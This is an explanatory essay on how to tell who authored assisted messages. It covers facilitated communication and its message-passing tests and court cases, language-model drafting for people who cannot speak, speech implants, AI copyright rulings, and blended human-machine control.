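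Somebody still has to decide which skills are essential, and Justice Scalia's complaint about arbitrary rules applies here too. Golfers once had to judge distance by eye or with printed notes. Until 2019 the rules banned electronic distance meters unless an event's organisers allowed them, and since then the rules have allowed them unless the organisers prohibit them. Judging distance was still a skill, but golf's governing bodies decided that players no longer had to show it.

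The golf rule would probably not have excluded Leeper, because being tall is neither a skill nor a judgment, and his blades did not take over anything a runner does. Athletics excluded him because of how much the blades helped, while golf's rule is mainly about the kind of help a device gives.

### Compensation by a writing or coding assistant

For some AI tools, we can still roughly define compensation. A programmer who has lost the use of her hands may know that she used to type 60 words a minute. Speech software that gets her back to 60 compensates for the injury, and her old typing speed serves as a benchmark, much as height does for a sprinter. But if the assistant also writes whole functions from her description, it does more than replace her hands, and her old typing speed can't be used to judge how much of that help would be fair.

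The dyslexic writer from the previous section has never written without dyslexia, so an examiner has no earlier work to compare with. The examiner could try to estimate her natural level from other abilities, for instance by having her explain her argument aloud and allowing an AI editor to bring her written work up to the same standard. This would be a much worse formula than MASH, because thighs and shins grow roughly in proportion, while plenty of people without any impairment speak brilliantly and write badly. Dyslexia may also have affected how much she read as a child, so without it she might have had different ideas as well as better spelling.

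The assistant's help is also not limited to making up for the impairment. A chatbot asked to fix a weak paragraph may return one better than the writer, or most of her rivals, could have written in any circumstances. Its abilities also change with each new model. World Athletics requires applicants to state the make and model of a blade, but if an exam board approved an AI model in the same way, the approval could be out of date within months.

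The typical rival is not a very useful baseline either for judging whether AI help gives someone an advantage, because many rivals now use the same tools. If every applicant for a job has a chatbot write the covering letter, perhaps none of them gains an advantage over the others, but the employer can no longer tell from the letters who can write.

It seems more promising to limit what the tool does, as athletics limits the height of the blade. Suppose a physics student writes "the readings was effected by the heat". An editor that changes this to "the readings were affected by the heat" deals with a difficulty that dyslexia can cause. If it adds "which suggests that the sensor was faulty", it has interpreted the experiment for her. Golf's rule would allow the first change and forbid the second, because a physics report tests how well she interprets the readings and usually doesn't test spelling.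 Applying the rule doesn't require an estimate of how well she would have written without the tool. In a spelling test, the rule would forbid the first change. A coding assistant that closes a bracket does little of what a programming test measures, but one that chooses the algorithm may do most of it.

Such a limit is harder to enforce on a chatbot than on a blade. An official can measure a runner's height before the race, but a chatbot asked to "fix the grammar" may also reorder the argument, and the writer may not notice. An organiser could supply software that corrects only single words, and presume that anyone who uses it has no unfair advantage. Disabled writers would then not have to commission tests like Grabowski's.

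Advantage is still a poor guide to whose action something is. Leeper's blades may have given him several inches of height that he had no claim to, but he ran the whole race himself, and nobody in the case suggested otherwise. Conversely, a novelist too busy to write a birthday speech might have a chatbot write one that is much duller than hers would have been. The chatbot gave her no advantage as a writer, yet she did not write the speech. Golf's rule comes closer to the question of attribution, since a player who lets a device choose her club has not chosen it herself, even if the choice is bad.

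## Authorship: testing who produced a message

The novelist who has a chatbot write her birthday speech knows she didn't write it, but with some kinds of help, the people involved can be wrong about who wrote the words. The best-studied example is facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand, wrist or arm while they type or point to letters.

### How facilitated communication works

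Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, brought it to the United States in 1989. Its supporters believe that many people who cannot speak know what they want to say but cannot control their movements well enough to say or type it. The helper steadies the person's hand and pulls it back after each letter to keep the finger from hitting the same key repeatedly. The helper should gradually reduce this support until the person types alone.

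Early results seemed spectacular. Education Week (1992) described a boy who could name all 50 state capitals soon after he began to have some success with the method. Biklen told the paper he had a "hunch" that the vast majority of autistic people had such academic abilities.

Many people communicate with the help of a device, and nobody doubts that the words are theirs. The physicist Stephen Hawking used a speech generator that responded to twitches of his cheek. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, points out that such tools work without a helper. In facilitated communication, the helper touches the hand that picks the letters, can spell, and usually knows the question, so the helper could be choosing the words. Ines's assistant could have put her knight on a square of his own choosing, but Ines would have seen it and objected. A person who can neither speak nor write alone may be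 able to object only by typing with the same helper.

The value of the method therefore depends on who chooses the letters. If the disabled person chooses them, she can speak for herself, perhaps for the first time, but if the helper does, other people will take the helper's words for hers.

### The message-passing test

Watching a pair type doesn't reveal who is choosing the letters, because the two hands move together. Researchers instead control what each of them knows:

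1. The tester shows the disabled person a picture, say of a cup, which the helper cannot see.
2. The tester shows the helper a picture that the person cannot see. In some rounds it is the same cup, and in others it is something else, such as a hat.
3. The pair types the name of the picture in the usual way.
4. After many rounds, the tester compares the typed words with both sets of pictures.

The pair should type "cup" whatever the helper saw if the person is the author, but "hat" whenever the helper saw a hat if the helper is the author. The rounds in which both see the cup show whether the pair can type a name at all under test conditions, but not who the author is.

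Wheeler and colleagues ran this experiment in 1993 with a T-shaped screen between the pictures. According to Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi's *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (2014), the pairs never typed the right name when the pictures differed. The Supreme Court of Kansas noted in *State v. Warden* (1995) that all 12 autistic people in the experiment had reportedly been holding conversations by this method. The court also reported that when the helper saw a picture, 43 percent of the typed labels matched a picture, but half of those matched only the helper's. The two pictures were the same in half of these rounds, so the pairs were about as good at naming the helper's picture whether or not the disabled person had seen it.

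Those 12 cases may have been unrepresentative, so Saloviita and his colleagues tested every regular user of the method in two Finnish schools, 11 pupils aged 7 to 15 who had used it for one to three years. School staff considered six of them to be of normal or even superior intelligence because of what they had typed. When the helpers knew the answer, the pairs got 81 of 100 items right. When the helpers didn't know it, or couldn't see the keyboard, the pairs got 3 of 190 at least partly right.

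The wrong answers also help show who produced the message. In one task, the pupil saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit while the helper saw only the word "sleeps". Several pairs typed "girl sleeps" or something similar, and none mentioned a rabbit. In a reading task where pupil and helper saw different words, the pairs typed the helper's word in 35 of 72 rounds. When the helper's eyes were closed, no pupil could type even their own name. The researcher then quietly turned the letter card face down. Two pupils turned it back over, but the other seven kept "typing" on the blank side.

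Schlosser and colleagues reviewed the published research for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication in *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014). They counted only experiments as evidence of authorship and excluded analyses of the style or content of typed messages, because researchers doing such analyses usually assume that the disabled person wrote the messages. They found 27 studies that compared informed helpers with uninformed ones, and called the evidence for control by the helper "unequivocal". One Italian study of five people was a partial exception, because about half of the answers were acceptable even when the helper had been out of the room. But its report did not make clear who had judged the answers or whether the helpers knew the set of possible questions.

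### How a helper can write without knowing it

Psychologists attribute the typing to the helpers' ideomotor movements, which are small movements people make without intending or noticing them, as when friends push the pointer around a Ouija board. These results therefore don't mean that the helpers were lying.

Suppose a helper has seen the cup and the pair has typed "c", so she expects a "u". The hand she is holding drifts over the keys, and she has to keep judging when to hold it back and when to let it go. If she resists slightly less as the finger nears "u", it will tend to land there. She will feel as if the other person is pushing towards the letter. When a sensible word appears on the screen, she becomes more confident that the other person is spelling it.

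Boynton, a former helper who now campaigns against the method, learned this through an accusation of abuse. She writes in *Call for a Rigorous and Scrupulous Investigation of FC/S2C/RPM* that the allegation, typed with her support in the early 1990s, turned out to be false. Others have continued to believe in the method despite such evidence. *False Allegations of Abuse*, a list of cases kept by critics of the method, includes the case of a father in Prince Edward Island, Canada, who was barred from seeing his daughter for six months after staff at her group home typed an accusation with her. A psychologist found the daughter incapable of making the accusation, but the helper still believed in the method. After Saloviita and colleagues reported their results to the two Finnish schools, one stopped using the method and the other continued.

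A helper's honesty is therefore very weak evidence about who wrote a message, and relying on it can do great harm. Education Week (1993) reported that a teenage girl in New York State, whose hand an aide was supporting, accused her father of more than 200 rapes, and that a court eventually dismissed the charges.

### Letterboards that the helper holds

In two newer methods, the rapid prompting method and spelling to communicate, the helper holds up a board of letters and gives spoken prompts or gestures while the speller points, without touching the speller's hand. This removes the most obvious way to steer the finger, but the helper can still move the board, time a prompt so that it hints at a letter, or decide which letters count.

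*Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, published in The Transmitter in 2026, describes a forthcoming review by Schlosser and colleagues, who found 5,856 published studies that mention rapid prompting or its variants. None of the studies adequately tested who the author was. The National Autism Center (2026) calls such methods long-discredited approaches under new names. "Discredited" is fair for the versions in which the helper holds the hand, which repeatedly failed authorship tests. For letterboards, the main problem so far is that hardly anyone has tested authorship. One team tested a mother and her son and found no sign that the son was the author, but withdrew the study before publication because the mother revoked her consent.

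The methods are spreading despite the lack of tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. appointed two autistic spellers to a federal autism panel, and that three other members said their adult children were learning to spell this way.

Supporters point instead to a 2020 study by the psychologist Vikram Jaswal, who tracked the eyes of people using a letterboard and concluded that they were spelling their own thoughts. Someone who never looks at the letters can hardly be choosing them, but a prompt or a shift of the board could direct the eyes as well as the finger. Saloviita and colleagues mention an earlier eye-tracking study in which the user's gaze was loosely related to his pointing even though he failed the message-passing test.

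### The case against demanding proof

Defenders presume competence, which means they assume that a person who cannot speak still understands and has something to say, because treating a thinking person as if she had no thoughts is a terrible mistake. Schools don't ask speaking pupils to prove that their words are their own. A paediatrician who testified for a letterboard user in Pennsylvania was more worried about falsely accusing someone of not communicating than about a helper unknowingly replacing that person's words.

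This is a good reason to assume that the person understands, but it doesn't show that the typed words are hers. One of the Finnish pupils could write his name with a pen and no help. When a helper whose eyes were closed assisted him, the result was "gåujy". Someone who presumes he is competent has more reason to check the method, because it may be replacing what he would say himself. Schlosser, in an earlier interview with The Transmitter, called overlaying one's own voice on another person's "a human rights violation".

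Another objection is that tests make people anxious, and an anxious person may be unable to find the right word. Saloviita and colleagues tried to address this by having the school's own speech therapist run the tests, in familiar rooms and without screens, and by accepting rough descriptions as well as exact names. The results were no better. Anxiety could explain silence or nonsense, but it doesn't explain why pupils gave the word on the helper's card, or why the same pupils did so well when the helper knew the answer.

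Some defenders reject the comparison with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people around him. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, an advocacy publication, objects that this puts autistic people on a level with horses. That complaint is understandable, but the comparison is about cues from the helper, which can influence very intelligent people too. The publication also finds it contradictory for sceptics to say both that the helper makes the pointing accurate and that the speller isn't pointing where the helper says. The two claims are compatible, because a helper can cue some letters and misread others.

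The Pennsylvania student's case shows how hard it is to respect a person's wishes about being tested. He and his parents sued a school district for refusing to provide a letterboard helper. *Spelling to Communicate Goes on Trial*, an account by a critic who worked with the district's lawyers, describes a December 2024 hearing where his mother held the board. The student and his mother first spelled out that the test was an insulting attempt to keep him from testifying. If he wrote that, the court should take his objection seriously. But the objection came through the same letterboard, so nobody could know whether it was his without first establishing who wrote the messages, which was the purpose of the test.

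The judge made it clear that she expected cooperation. The student then saw a picture, hidden from his mother, of a tornado approaching a house. He and his mother spelled "Sweets with kids". After she saw the picture, they added "That is before they arrive in Oz." Only his mother's information had changed between the two answers. An expert for the family suggested that the student had been unwilling to do the task, not unable. One round can't rule that out, which is a reason to run more.

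David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, told The Transmitter that some autistic people may benefit from these methods, especially those who go on to spell independently. He wants message-passing tests with enough people to see for whom the methods work. This seems the right response to the defenders' best point, that a hundred failures by other people don't prove that a particular person isn't writing her own messages. She can take the test herself, with a helper she trusts, on several days, and stop whenever she likes.

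### Typed testimony in court

The defendant in *State v. Warden* worked at a residential institute in Kansas, where a 12-year-old autistic boy accused him of sexual abuse. A speech pathologist supported the boy's wrist in the interviews and at the trial, and she heard every question. Warden argued that the court should exclude the typed statements because scientists did not generally accept the method. The Supreme Court of Kansas held that it was simply "a method of communication", so the rule on scientific evidence did not apply and the jury could decide how much weight to give the statements. The jurors also had evidence that Warden had admitted sexual contact to a detective and a colleague, although he withdrew the admission at trial.

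Calling the method communication assumes that the boy was the one communicating. A New York appeals court, in a case that the Kansas judges discussed, had compared the helper to a Spanish interpreter, whom courts accept without scientific proof. But another Spanish speaker can check an interpreter's work, and there may be nobody who can check a helper's. The New York judges saw the need for a check and endorsed questioning the girl in that case while the helper was out of the room. The trial court carried out tests and then excluded her statements.

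The Indiana Court of Appeals adopted a similar procedure in *The Hope Source v. B.T.* (2017). The witness was a boy with autism who typed on a tablet while a helper held the shoulder of his shirt. Before he could testify this way, the trial judge had to ask questions designed to expose any influence from the helper and be satisfied that the words were the boy's own. The boy's side had the burden of proof. The appeals judges noted that courts had moved from asking whether the science was reliable to examining how the method worked for the particular witness. In a 2002 Iowa case, for instance, the judge watched a man type with his sister's help and concluded that she was directing his finger to the keys.

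Such questions need careful design, as *State of New Jersey v. Marjorie Anna Stubblefield* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2017) illustrates. Stubblefield, a professor at Rutgers University, had spent two years helping D.J., a man with severe cerebral palsy who could not speak, to type. In 2011 she told his family that she and D.J. had had sex and were in love. His brother asked D.J. questions that he thought only D.J. could answer, while Stubblefield supported the typing. To "Who is Georgia?" they typed that Georgia "in high school worked for mom". The family said this was wrong because Georgia was an aunt's sister, but Stubblefield said it was right because Georgia had looked after D.J. when he was of high-school age.

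The brother had the right idea, but nobody had decided beforehand what would count as a correct answer, and it was unclear how much Stubblefield had learned about the family in two years. Testing with randomly chosen pictures avoids both problems.

A jury convicted Stubblefield of aggravated sexual assault. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had excluded too much of the other defence evidence, including the typed answers about Georgia and a video of Crossley assessing D.J. The ruling did not rest on accepting facilitated communication as science, which Stubblefield no longer asked the court to do. Crossley testified that D.J. answered 43 of 45 questions correctly without physical support, although she was holding the devices on which he answered. The appeals judges thought that jurors could watch the video and judge it for themselves. That is a fair rule about who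 should weigh evidence, but people can't detect an ideomotor cue just by watching closely. A jury would learn more from a test in which the person holding the device did not know the answers.

A witness who passes a test of authorship hasn't shown that every earlier message was his. The boy in *Warden* was one of two pupils, out of nine, who conveyed a practised word to a second helper in a test at the institute. That is some evidence that he could send a word, but much weaker evidence that he authored an accusation made on another day, with a helper who could hear the questions.

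### A general form of the test

The same test works for any assisted message, because the message depends on what the person contributes and on what the helper knows or prefers. A tester can hold the helper's information fixed, vary something that only the person knows or wants, and see whether the message changes to match. The tester can then keep the person's contribution fixed and vary the helper's information. Content comes from the person or the helper according to whose changes it follows, and some content will follow both.

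The tester should decide beforehand what counts as a match and allow for lucky guesses. A helper who knows that there are four equally likely pictures will guess right a quarter of the time. The chance of guessing at least eight out of ten correctly is about 1 in 2,400.

Suppose Leila owns a restaurant and has an AI system answer complaints. The system sees the complaint, her old replies and a short note from her, and she believes that she decides who gets a refund. To test this, a friend gives her the same complaint about cold soup 20 times. Each time, a shuffled card determines whether she should aim for a refund or a refusal. She writes her usual kind of note, such as "fair enough" for a refund and "he ate all of it" for a refusal. The system has the same old replies each time and no memory of earlier rounds. They then do another 20 rounds in which she writes "refund" or "no refund" instead.

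| Content of the reply | Leila aims for a refund (10 replies) | Leila aims to refuse (10 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Refund offered, usual notes | 10 | 9 |
| Refund offered, explicit notes | 10 | 0 |
| "An unusually busy evening" blamed, usual notes | 8 | 8 |
| "An unusually busy evening" blamed, explicit notes | 7 | 8 |

With Leila's usual notes, the system offers a refund almost every time, whatever she wants. She gets what she wants in 11 of the 20 replies, but this doesn't mean she makes about half of the decisions. With explicit notes, she makes the decision. She never mentioned a busy evening, so that excuse comes from the system with either kind of notes. The same reply can therefore contain her decision and the system's excuse.

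The friend could also keep Leila's note the same and remove her old replies. If the system then offered far fewer refunds, its tendency to offer them would have come from those replies. She wrote them, so in a sense she would be the source of that tendency, but not of today's decision. A human helper who has known someone for years can also guess well what that person wants. As long as Leila wants what she usually wants, a guess and an instruction produce the same letter, so the test has to include occasions when she wants something else.

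An AI system is easier to test than a human helper in one way, because the tester can wipe its memory between rounds and control exactly which files it sees. But its replies can vary by chance, so comparing a single pair of replies proves little.

Asking Leila can't replace the test. She sincerely said that she decided on the refunds, but with her usual notes she was wrong. The Finnish helpers made the opposite mistake when they wrote whole sentences and believed that someone else had written them.

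The test shows where content came from, not whether the person endorses it. Leila might read the line about the busy evening, remember that it was true, and send it as her own explanation, much as the minister makes a promise that a staff member wrote. She might also type "no refund" in anger and disagree with it an hour later, although the refusal came entirely from her. Another owner could send every reply unread and get the same test results as Leila.

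## Authorship when a language model drafts the words

People who speak by typing have a more pressing reason than Leila to let a machine draft for them. Many use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the methods and devices of people who cannot rely on speech. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAC users typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, while people talking aloud manage 125 to 185. By the time an AAC user has typed a joke, the conversation may have moved on. A language model that finishes sentences could narrow the gap, but then some of the words would come from the model.

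### A model trained on one man's conversations

Tobias Weinberg, the lead researcher of that study, lost his ability to speak as a teenager. He types on his phone and shows people the screen. For seven months, an app saved all 19,764 messages he typed in face-to-face conversations. He and his colleagues then trained an existing language model further on these messages so that it would continue a sentence the way he would. He used the model every day for three months. Its suggestion appeared in grey after his own words, and he could accept all of it, accept only the first few words, or ignore it and keep typing.

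The project changed how Weinberg talked before the model existed. He knew a model would learn from his words, so he swore less and held back some dark jokes. Once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour, so that no record would remain. Before training, the researchers also filtered out 269 messages for offensive language, partly because Weinberg didn't trust the model to swear only when appropriate. Leaving the swearing to him seems sensible, but it meant the model learned from a more polite version of him than his friends know.

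He accepted suggestions in only 153 of the 6,564 messages he wrote over the three months, and most often he took a single word. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without them, but his speed varied so much from message to message that the difference may have little to do with the model. He was already typing about twice as fast as most AAC users, and someone slower might rely on the suggestions far more.

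Some of the suggestions he accepted went beyond what he had planned to say. As he described another researcher's study, the model completed his sentence with "and later analyzed the themes in the responses," which he kept because it was accurate. In another message he typed only 8 of the 25 words, and the model supplied the rest in his usual mixture of Spanish and English. He felt that these suggestions let him express more with less effort. But he also noticed that the suggestions steered conversations towards familiar phrases, and they brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to someone at an academic event.

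People often read Weinberg's screen while he types, and some mistook grey suggestions he hadn't accepted for something he was saying. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." He wrote nearly all of his messages without the model's help, but the friend couldn't tell which ones.

A study of one man, who also helped design the app, can't show how common these experiences are, but it recorded things an outside observer would have missed, such as the jokes he decided not to make. In an earlier study, Weinberg and colleagues found that some AAC users would give up some authorship to make a joke in time, while others worried that AI would change how they saw themselves. Giving up some authorship makes sense for a joke, which is worth little if it comes late, but not for a witness statement, where the exact words matter more than a few minutes.

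### Recovering a sentence and composing one

Language models do a different job in speech implants. These are brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn recorded brain activity into commands for a computer or machine. Electrodes record signals from the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles while the person tries to talk. The signals are noisy and usually fit several sentences, so the system also considers how likely each sentence is in ordinary English. In simplified form, it gives every candidate a score and displays the one with the highest:

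score = (how well the sentence fits the brain signals) × (how likely the sentence is in general)

Suppose a farmer with such an implant tries to say "Bring me the goat."

| Candidate sentence | Fit with the signals | Likelihood in English | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the goat" | 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.00012 |
| "Bring me the coat" | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

When a farmer tries to ask for a goat through a speech implant, the signals favour "goat" over "coat" by two to one, but people ask for coats fifty times as often, so the language model picks "coat". A language model generally makes an implant more accurate, because people mostly say ordinary things. The errors it introduces also tend to sound ordinary, so they are hard for a listener to notice.

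The speaker can notice the system's errors if he sees the text. *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), an article from the US National Institutes of Health, describes Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. He used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. The system chose from 125,000 words, and he could rate each sentence and correct it with a cursor he moved with his eyes or brain activity. Of more than 180,000 sentences, he rated 79 percent as correct or mostly correct, and he was able to correct 13 percent.

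Harrell and the farmer each have a sentence in mind, so the device's output can be right or wrong. If it is right, the words are as fully theirs as if they had dictated them. Weinberg had no sentence in mind when his model added the remark about themes, so he could judge whether the remark was true and whether he liked it, but not whether it was what he had been about to say.

Bradford Smith is a harder case. He has ALS and cannot speak. He was the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and it lets him move a cursor by thinking. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith invited questions on the social network X and had Musk's chatbot Grok draft replies. One reply included the phrase "typing this straight from my brain" and compared his early attempts at moving the cursor to "a drunk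 mouse". Smith later explained that he had asked Grok to turn a text into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

Smith is clearly accountable for the replies, since he asked for them and posted them under his own name. It is less clear who supplied their content. The comparison to a drunk mouse is his if it was in the text he gave Grok. Otherwise, he adopted Grok's description of his own experience, though he was at least the best person to judge its accuracy, as a politician is when a speechwriter drafts an anecdote about the politician's childhood.

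In another case, Smith said openly that the idea was not his. A friend wanted present ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, and Smith chose an option that suggested a bouquet of carrots from several written by an AI. "What a creative and funny idea," he said afterwards. Smith still gave the advice, because he judged that it would suit the friend and passed it on, but he doesn't get credit for thinking of it.

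Tangermann also wonders whether Musk could be influencing Smith's answers, since Musk controls Neuralink, X and the company that makes Grok. The article gives no evidence that he did. But if a chatbot made every description of the implant slightly more enthusiastic, the bias would be hard to detect from the replies alone. Smith could check for it with a version of the message-passing test, giving Grok both favourable and unfavourable notes and comparing the drafts.

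### When a text feels like one's own

Writers who type at normal speed are also inconsistent about who wrote an AI draft. In earlier work, Draxler and colleagues described an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people often name themselves as authors of AI-generated text even though they don't feel that they are. Weinberg and colleagues' summary of the finding says that matching the text to the person's style did not remove the effect, and that people felt more ownership mainly when they had more influence over the text.

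In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested whether the design of a writing tool could preserve that feeling. Each of their 176 participants wrote three texts of at least 200 words: an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. The tool suggested one sentence at a time, only on request, and the writer could accept or ignore it. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, it also imitated the style of a sample of their writing.

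After each task, participants rated how much the text felt like theirs, how responsible they felt for it and how connected they felt to it. The first two results columns below compare the assisted texts with the unassisted email, and the last gives the effect of imitating the writer's style.

| Measure | Proposal, plain suggestions | Cover letter, "Emma" | Imitating the writer's style |
|---|---|---|---|
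| Felt ownership (scale of 1 to 7) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Mental effort (scale of 1 to 7) | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Share of the text from AI | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |

The drop in ownership is hard to interpret because each kind of help was paired with a different kind of text. People might feel less attached to a proposal for an imaginary project than to an email even if they wrote both alone. The result for style is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to get the imitation or not. But those who got it had also provided a sample of their own writing, which may have made them feel more involved.

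Participants whose style the tool imitated felt that the text was more their own, although they had written less of it. Helpers in facilitated communication made the opposite mistake, composing whole messages while feeling that they were only steadying a hand. Felt ownership is therefore poor evidence of authorship. A record of what a person typed is better evidence of how much of a letter she wrote.

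### Copyright and control over the expression

Copyright law's test of authorship doesn't depend on how the writer feels. The law protects expression, such as the particular words of a poem, and leaves the ideas behind it free for anyone to use. The U.S. Copyright Office's January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to AI. A person who uses AI "to assist rather than stand in for human creativity" can still get copyright in the result. Material can't be copyrighted if a human had too little control over its expressive elements.

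The Office's example of assistance is the country singer Randy Travis, who had a stroke. According to the National Law Review, he and his team used AI to recreate his voice for a new song, which the Office registered. The AI helped produce sounds that Travis and his team had already decided they wanted. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "lexical voice", a person's choice of words, from "prosodic voice", how the speech sounds. An AI can restore the sound without choosing any of the words. But the sound is much of what listeners admire in singing, so the registration doesn't settle who deserves credit for the performance.

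The Office treats prompts differently because it concluded that prompts alone give the user too little control over how a system carries out the idea. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes a demonstration in which the Office asked an image generator for a cat with glasses, wearing a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system supplied the breed, pose and facial expression, and added an unrequested human hand. The Office also concluded that revising prompts many times is just "re-rolling the dice", but left open the possibility that a future system might follow prompts closely enough to change the answer. An artist who uses her own drawing as the starting point has copyright in whatever parts of it are still visible in the output.

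In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in an image and named his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that an author has to be human, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Since Thaler claimed no creative part for himself, the ruling doesn't establish how much a person has to do to become the author of something made with AI.

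*Allen v. Perlmutter* concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that Jason Allen made with the generator Midjourney and that won an art prize at a state fair. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, chose an image and retouched it in Photoshop. The Copyright Office was willing to consider registering his own changes if he gave up any claim to the underlying AI image. Allen refused and sued.

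The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026) compares Allen to an art collector who commissions a painting and turns down several attempts before accepting one. The brief cites two older cases that show who counts as an author. In one, a man who told a printer in detail how to assemble a set of maps could be the author of the maps, because the printer only carried out his plan. In the other, a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author, because the programmers had to work out how to do it.

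Allen argues that artists have always been allowed to benefit from luck. He cites a 1951 decision in which a court said that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder might make an accidental change and then "adopt it as his". The Office answers that the copyist would still have made the change himself, whereas Midjourney produced the entire image.

Its best evidence is a set of twelve pictures that Midjourney made from the same prompt, "celadon owl pitcher". All of them show green, owl-shaped pitchers, but the shapes, shades of green and eyes differ. Since the prompt was the same each time, those differences can't have come from it. This is a good argument that the prompter didn't determine the details, but the pictures also show that the prompter did determine something. Others can't check how much Allen determined, because he has refused to disclose his prompts.

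A victory for the Office might also matter less for newer tools. The brief notes that Allen could only accept or reject each image as a whole, and that the case does not concern later systems that let users revise an image step by step. A writer who tells a chatbot to make the second sentence of a draft blunter has more control than Allen had. Both sides have asked the court to decide the case without a trial. Artificial Inventor's web page on the case, *Allen v Perlmutter*, lists a filing of 16 January 2026 as the latest event.

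Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that this approach is failing because nobody can reliably separate the human's contributions from the machine's when an AI system adapts to its user over many steps. They would give the copyright to the person who directed the work, without sorting out who contributed what. That could spare courts a great deal of trouble. But it is a rule about who should own a text, and adopting it because the text's origins are unknown doesn't make that person the source of every sentence.

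### One message and three tests

In many everyday cases, it is still possible to say where each part of a text came from. Suppose Hanna has ALS and types about 12 words a minute. Her brother Jonas has invited her to his wedding. She gives an AI system these notes: "can't come to wedding, travel too hard now. still angry about dad's house. love him." It drafts the following message, which she reads and sends unchanged:

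> Dear Jonas, I'm so sorry, but I can't come to the wedding, because travelling has become too hard for me. I know we haven't always agreed about Dad's house. I love you, and I'll raise a glass to you both on the day.

One could call Hanna the author because she supplied the content, because she determined the expression, or because she approved the result. The three tests give different answers for different parts of the message:

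| Part of the message | Did she supply the content? | Did she determine the expression? | Did she approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't come because travel is too hard | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| They "haven't always seen eye to eye" | Partly | No | Yes |
| She loves him | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| She will raise a glass | No | No | Yes |

For most personal messages, the content matters more than the wording. Jonas wants to know whether his sister is coming and how she feels about him, and he probably doesn't care who thought of "travelling has become". The judge of a poetry prize would care, and so would a copyright examiner, because copyright protects wording and not the news that somebody will miss a wedding. It would be a mistake to use copyright's test to decide in general whose message something is, since it would deny Hanna authorship of a refusal that came entirely from her.

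The content test is harder to apply than it looks, because changing the words can change the content. Hanna wrote that she was still angry, but the draft mentions a past disagreement, and Jonas could easily read that as an apology. Weinberg and colleagues, in their study of synthetic voices, cite research by Abdulhai and colleagues that found AI writing assistance can systematically shift users' intended meaning. Someone who checks only whether a draft covers all of her points may miss such a shift.

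Approval is the weakest test of the three. Hanna approved everything, so the test can't distinguish her love for her brother, which she expressed herself, from the raised glass, which the system made up. It would also make her the author of the verse in a printed wedding card if she read it, meant every word and signed her name, even though she didn't write it.

Hanna's approval is also weaker evidence of what she means when rejecting a sentence takes more effort. At 12 words a minute, she needs well over a minute to replace a 20-word sentence, but only a single tap to accept it. She may have noticed that "seen eye to eye" was too mild and decided that correcting it wasn't worth the effort. If she could type quickly, leaving the phrase in would be better evidence that it expressed what she meant.

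Approval, unlike the other tests, marks when a draft becomes something Hanna has said. Until she sends the message, she has told Jonas nothing, just as Weinberg had not yet said the grey words his friends were reading. Once she sends it, she has told her brother that she will raise a glass, and he can reasonably ask her about it afterwards. Some philosophers count being answerable for a text as a form of authorship. Hanna would be answerable for the toast in the same way if her nurse had written the message.

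## Control shared between a person and a machine

In shared control, a person's signals and a machine's own choices combine to produce one movement or output. Someone who steers a wheelchair or a robotic arm with the help of AI usually can't review the machine's changes beforehand, as she could with a written draft, because the machine makes them during the movement. She may see where the arm is going and still be unable to tell how much of the motion is hers.

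### Blending two commands

The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) · u_person + α · u_machine

Here u_person is the movement the person commands at a given moment, u_machine is the movement the machine would make by itself, and u is the movement the device actually makes. The weight α (alpha) ranges from 0, where the machine has no influence, to 1, where the person has none.

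Suppose Noor steers a robotic arm over a table. She wants the glass on the right and pushes her joystick to move the arm right at 10 cm per second. The machine heads for the cup on the left at the same speed. Counting movement to the right as positive, the rule gives:

| α | Noor's part | Machine's part | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | 0 | Moves right at 10 cm/s |
| 0.25 | +7.5 | −2.5 | Moves right at 5 cm/s |
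| 0.5 | +5 | −5 | Stands still |
| 0.75 | +2.5 | −7.5 | Moves left at 5 cm/s |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | Moves left at 10 cm/s |

Noor's share of the control shrinks steadily as α rises, but the outcome changes suddenly at 0.5. She still reaches the glass when α is below 0.5, though more slowly, but when α is above 0.5 she ends up at the cup, however long she holds the joystick.

If the machine also steers toward the glass, the arm moves right at 10 cm per second whatever the value of α. Noor might then supply only a tenth of the command and still get exactly the movement she asked for. So α is of little use in judging whose movement it was unless the person's command differs from the machine's.

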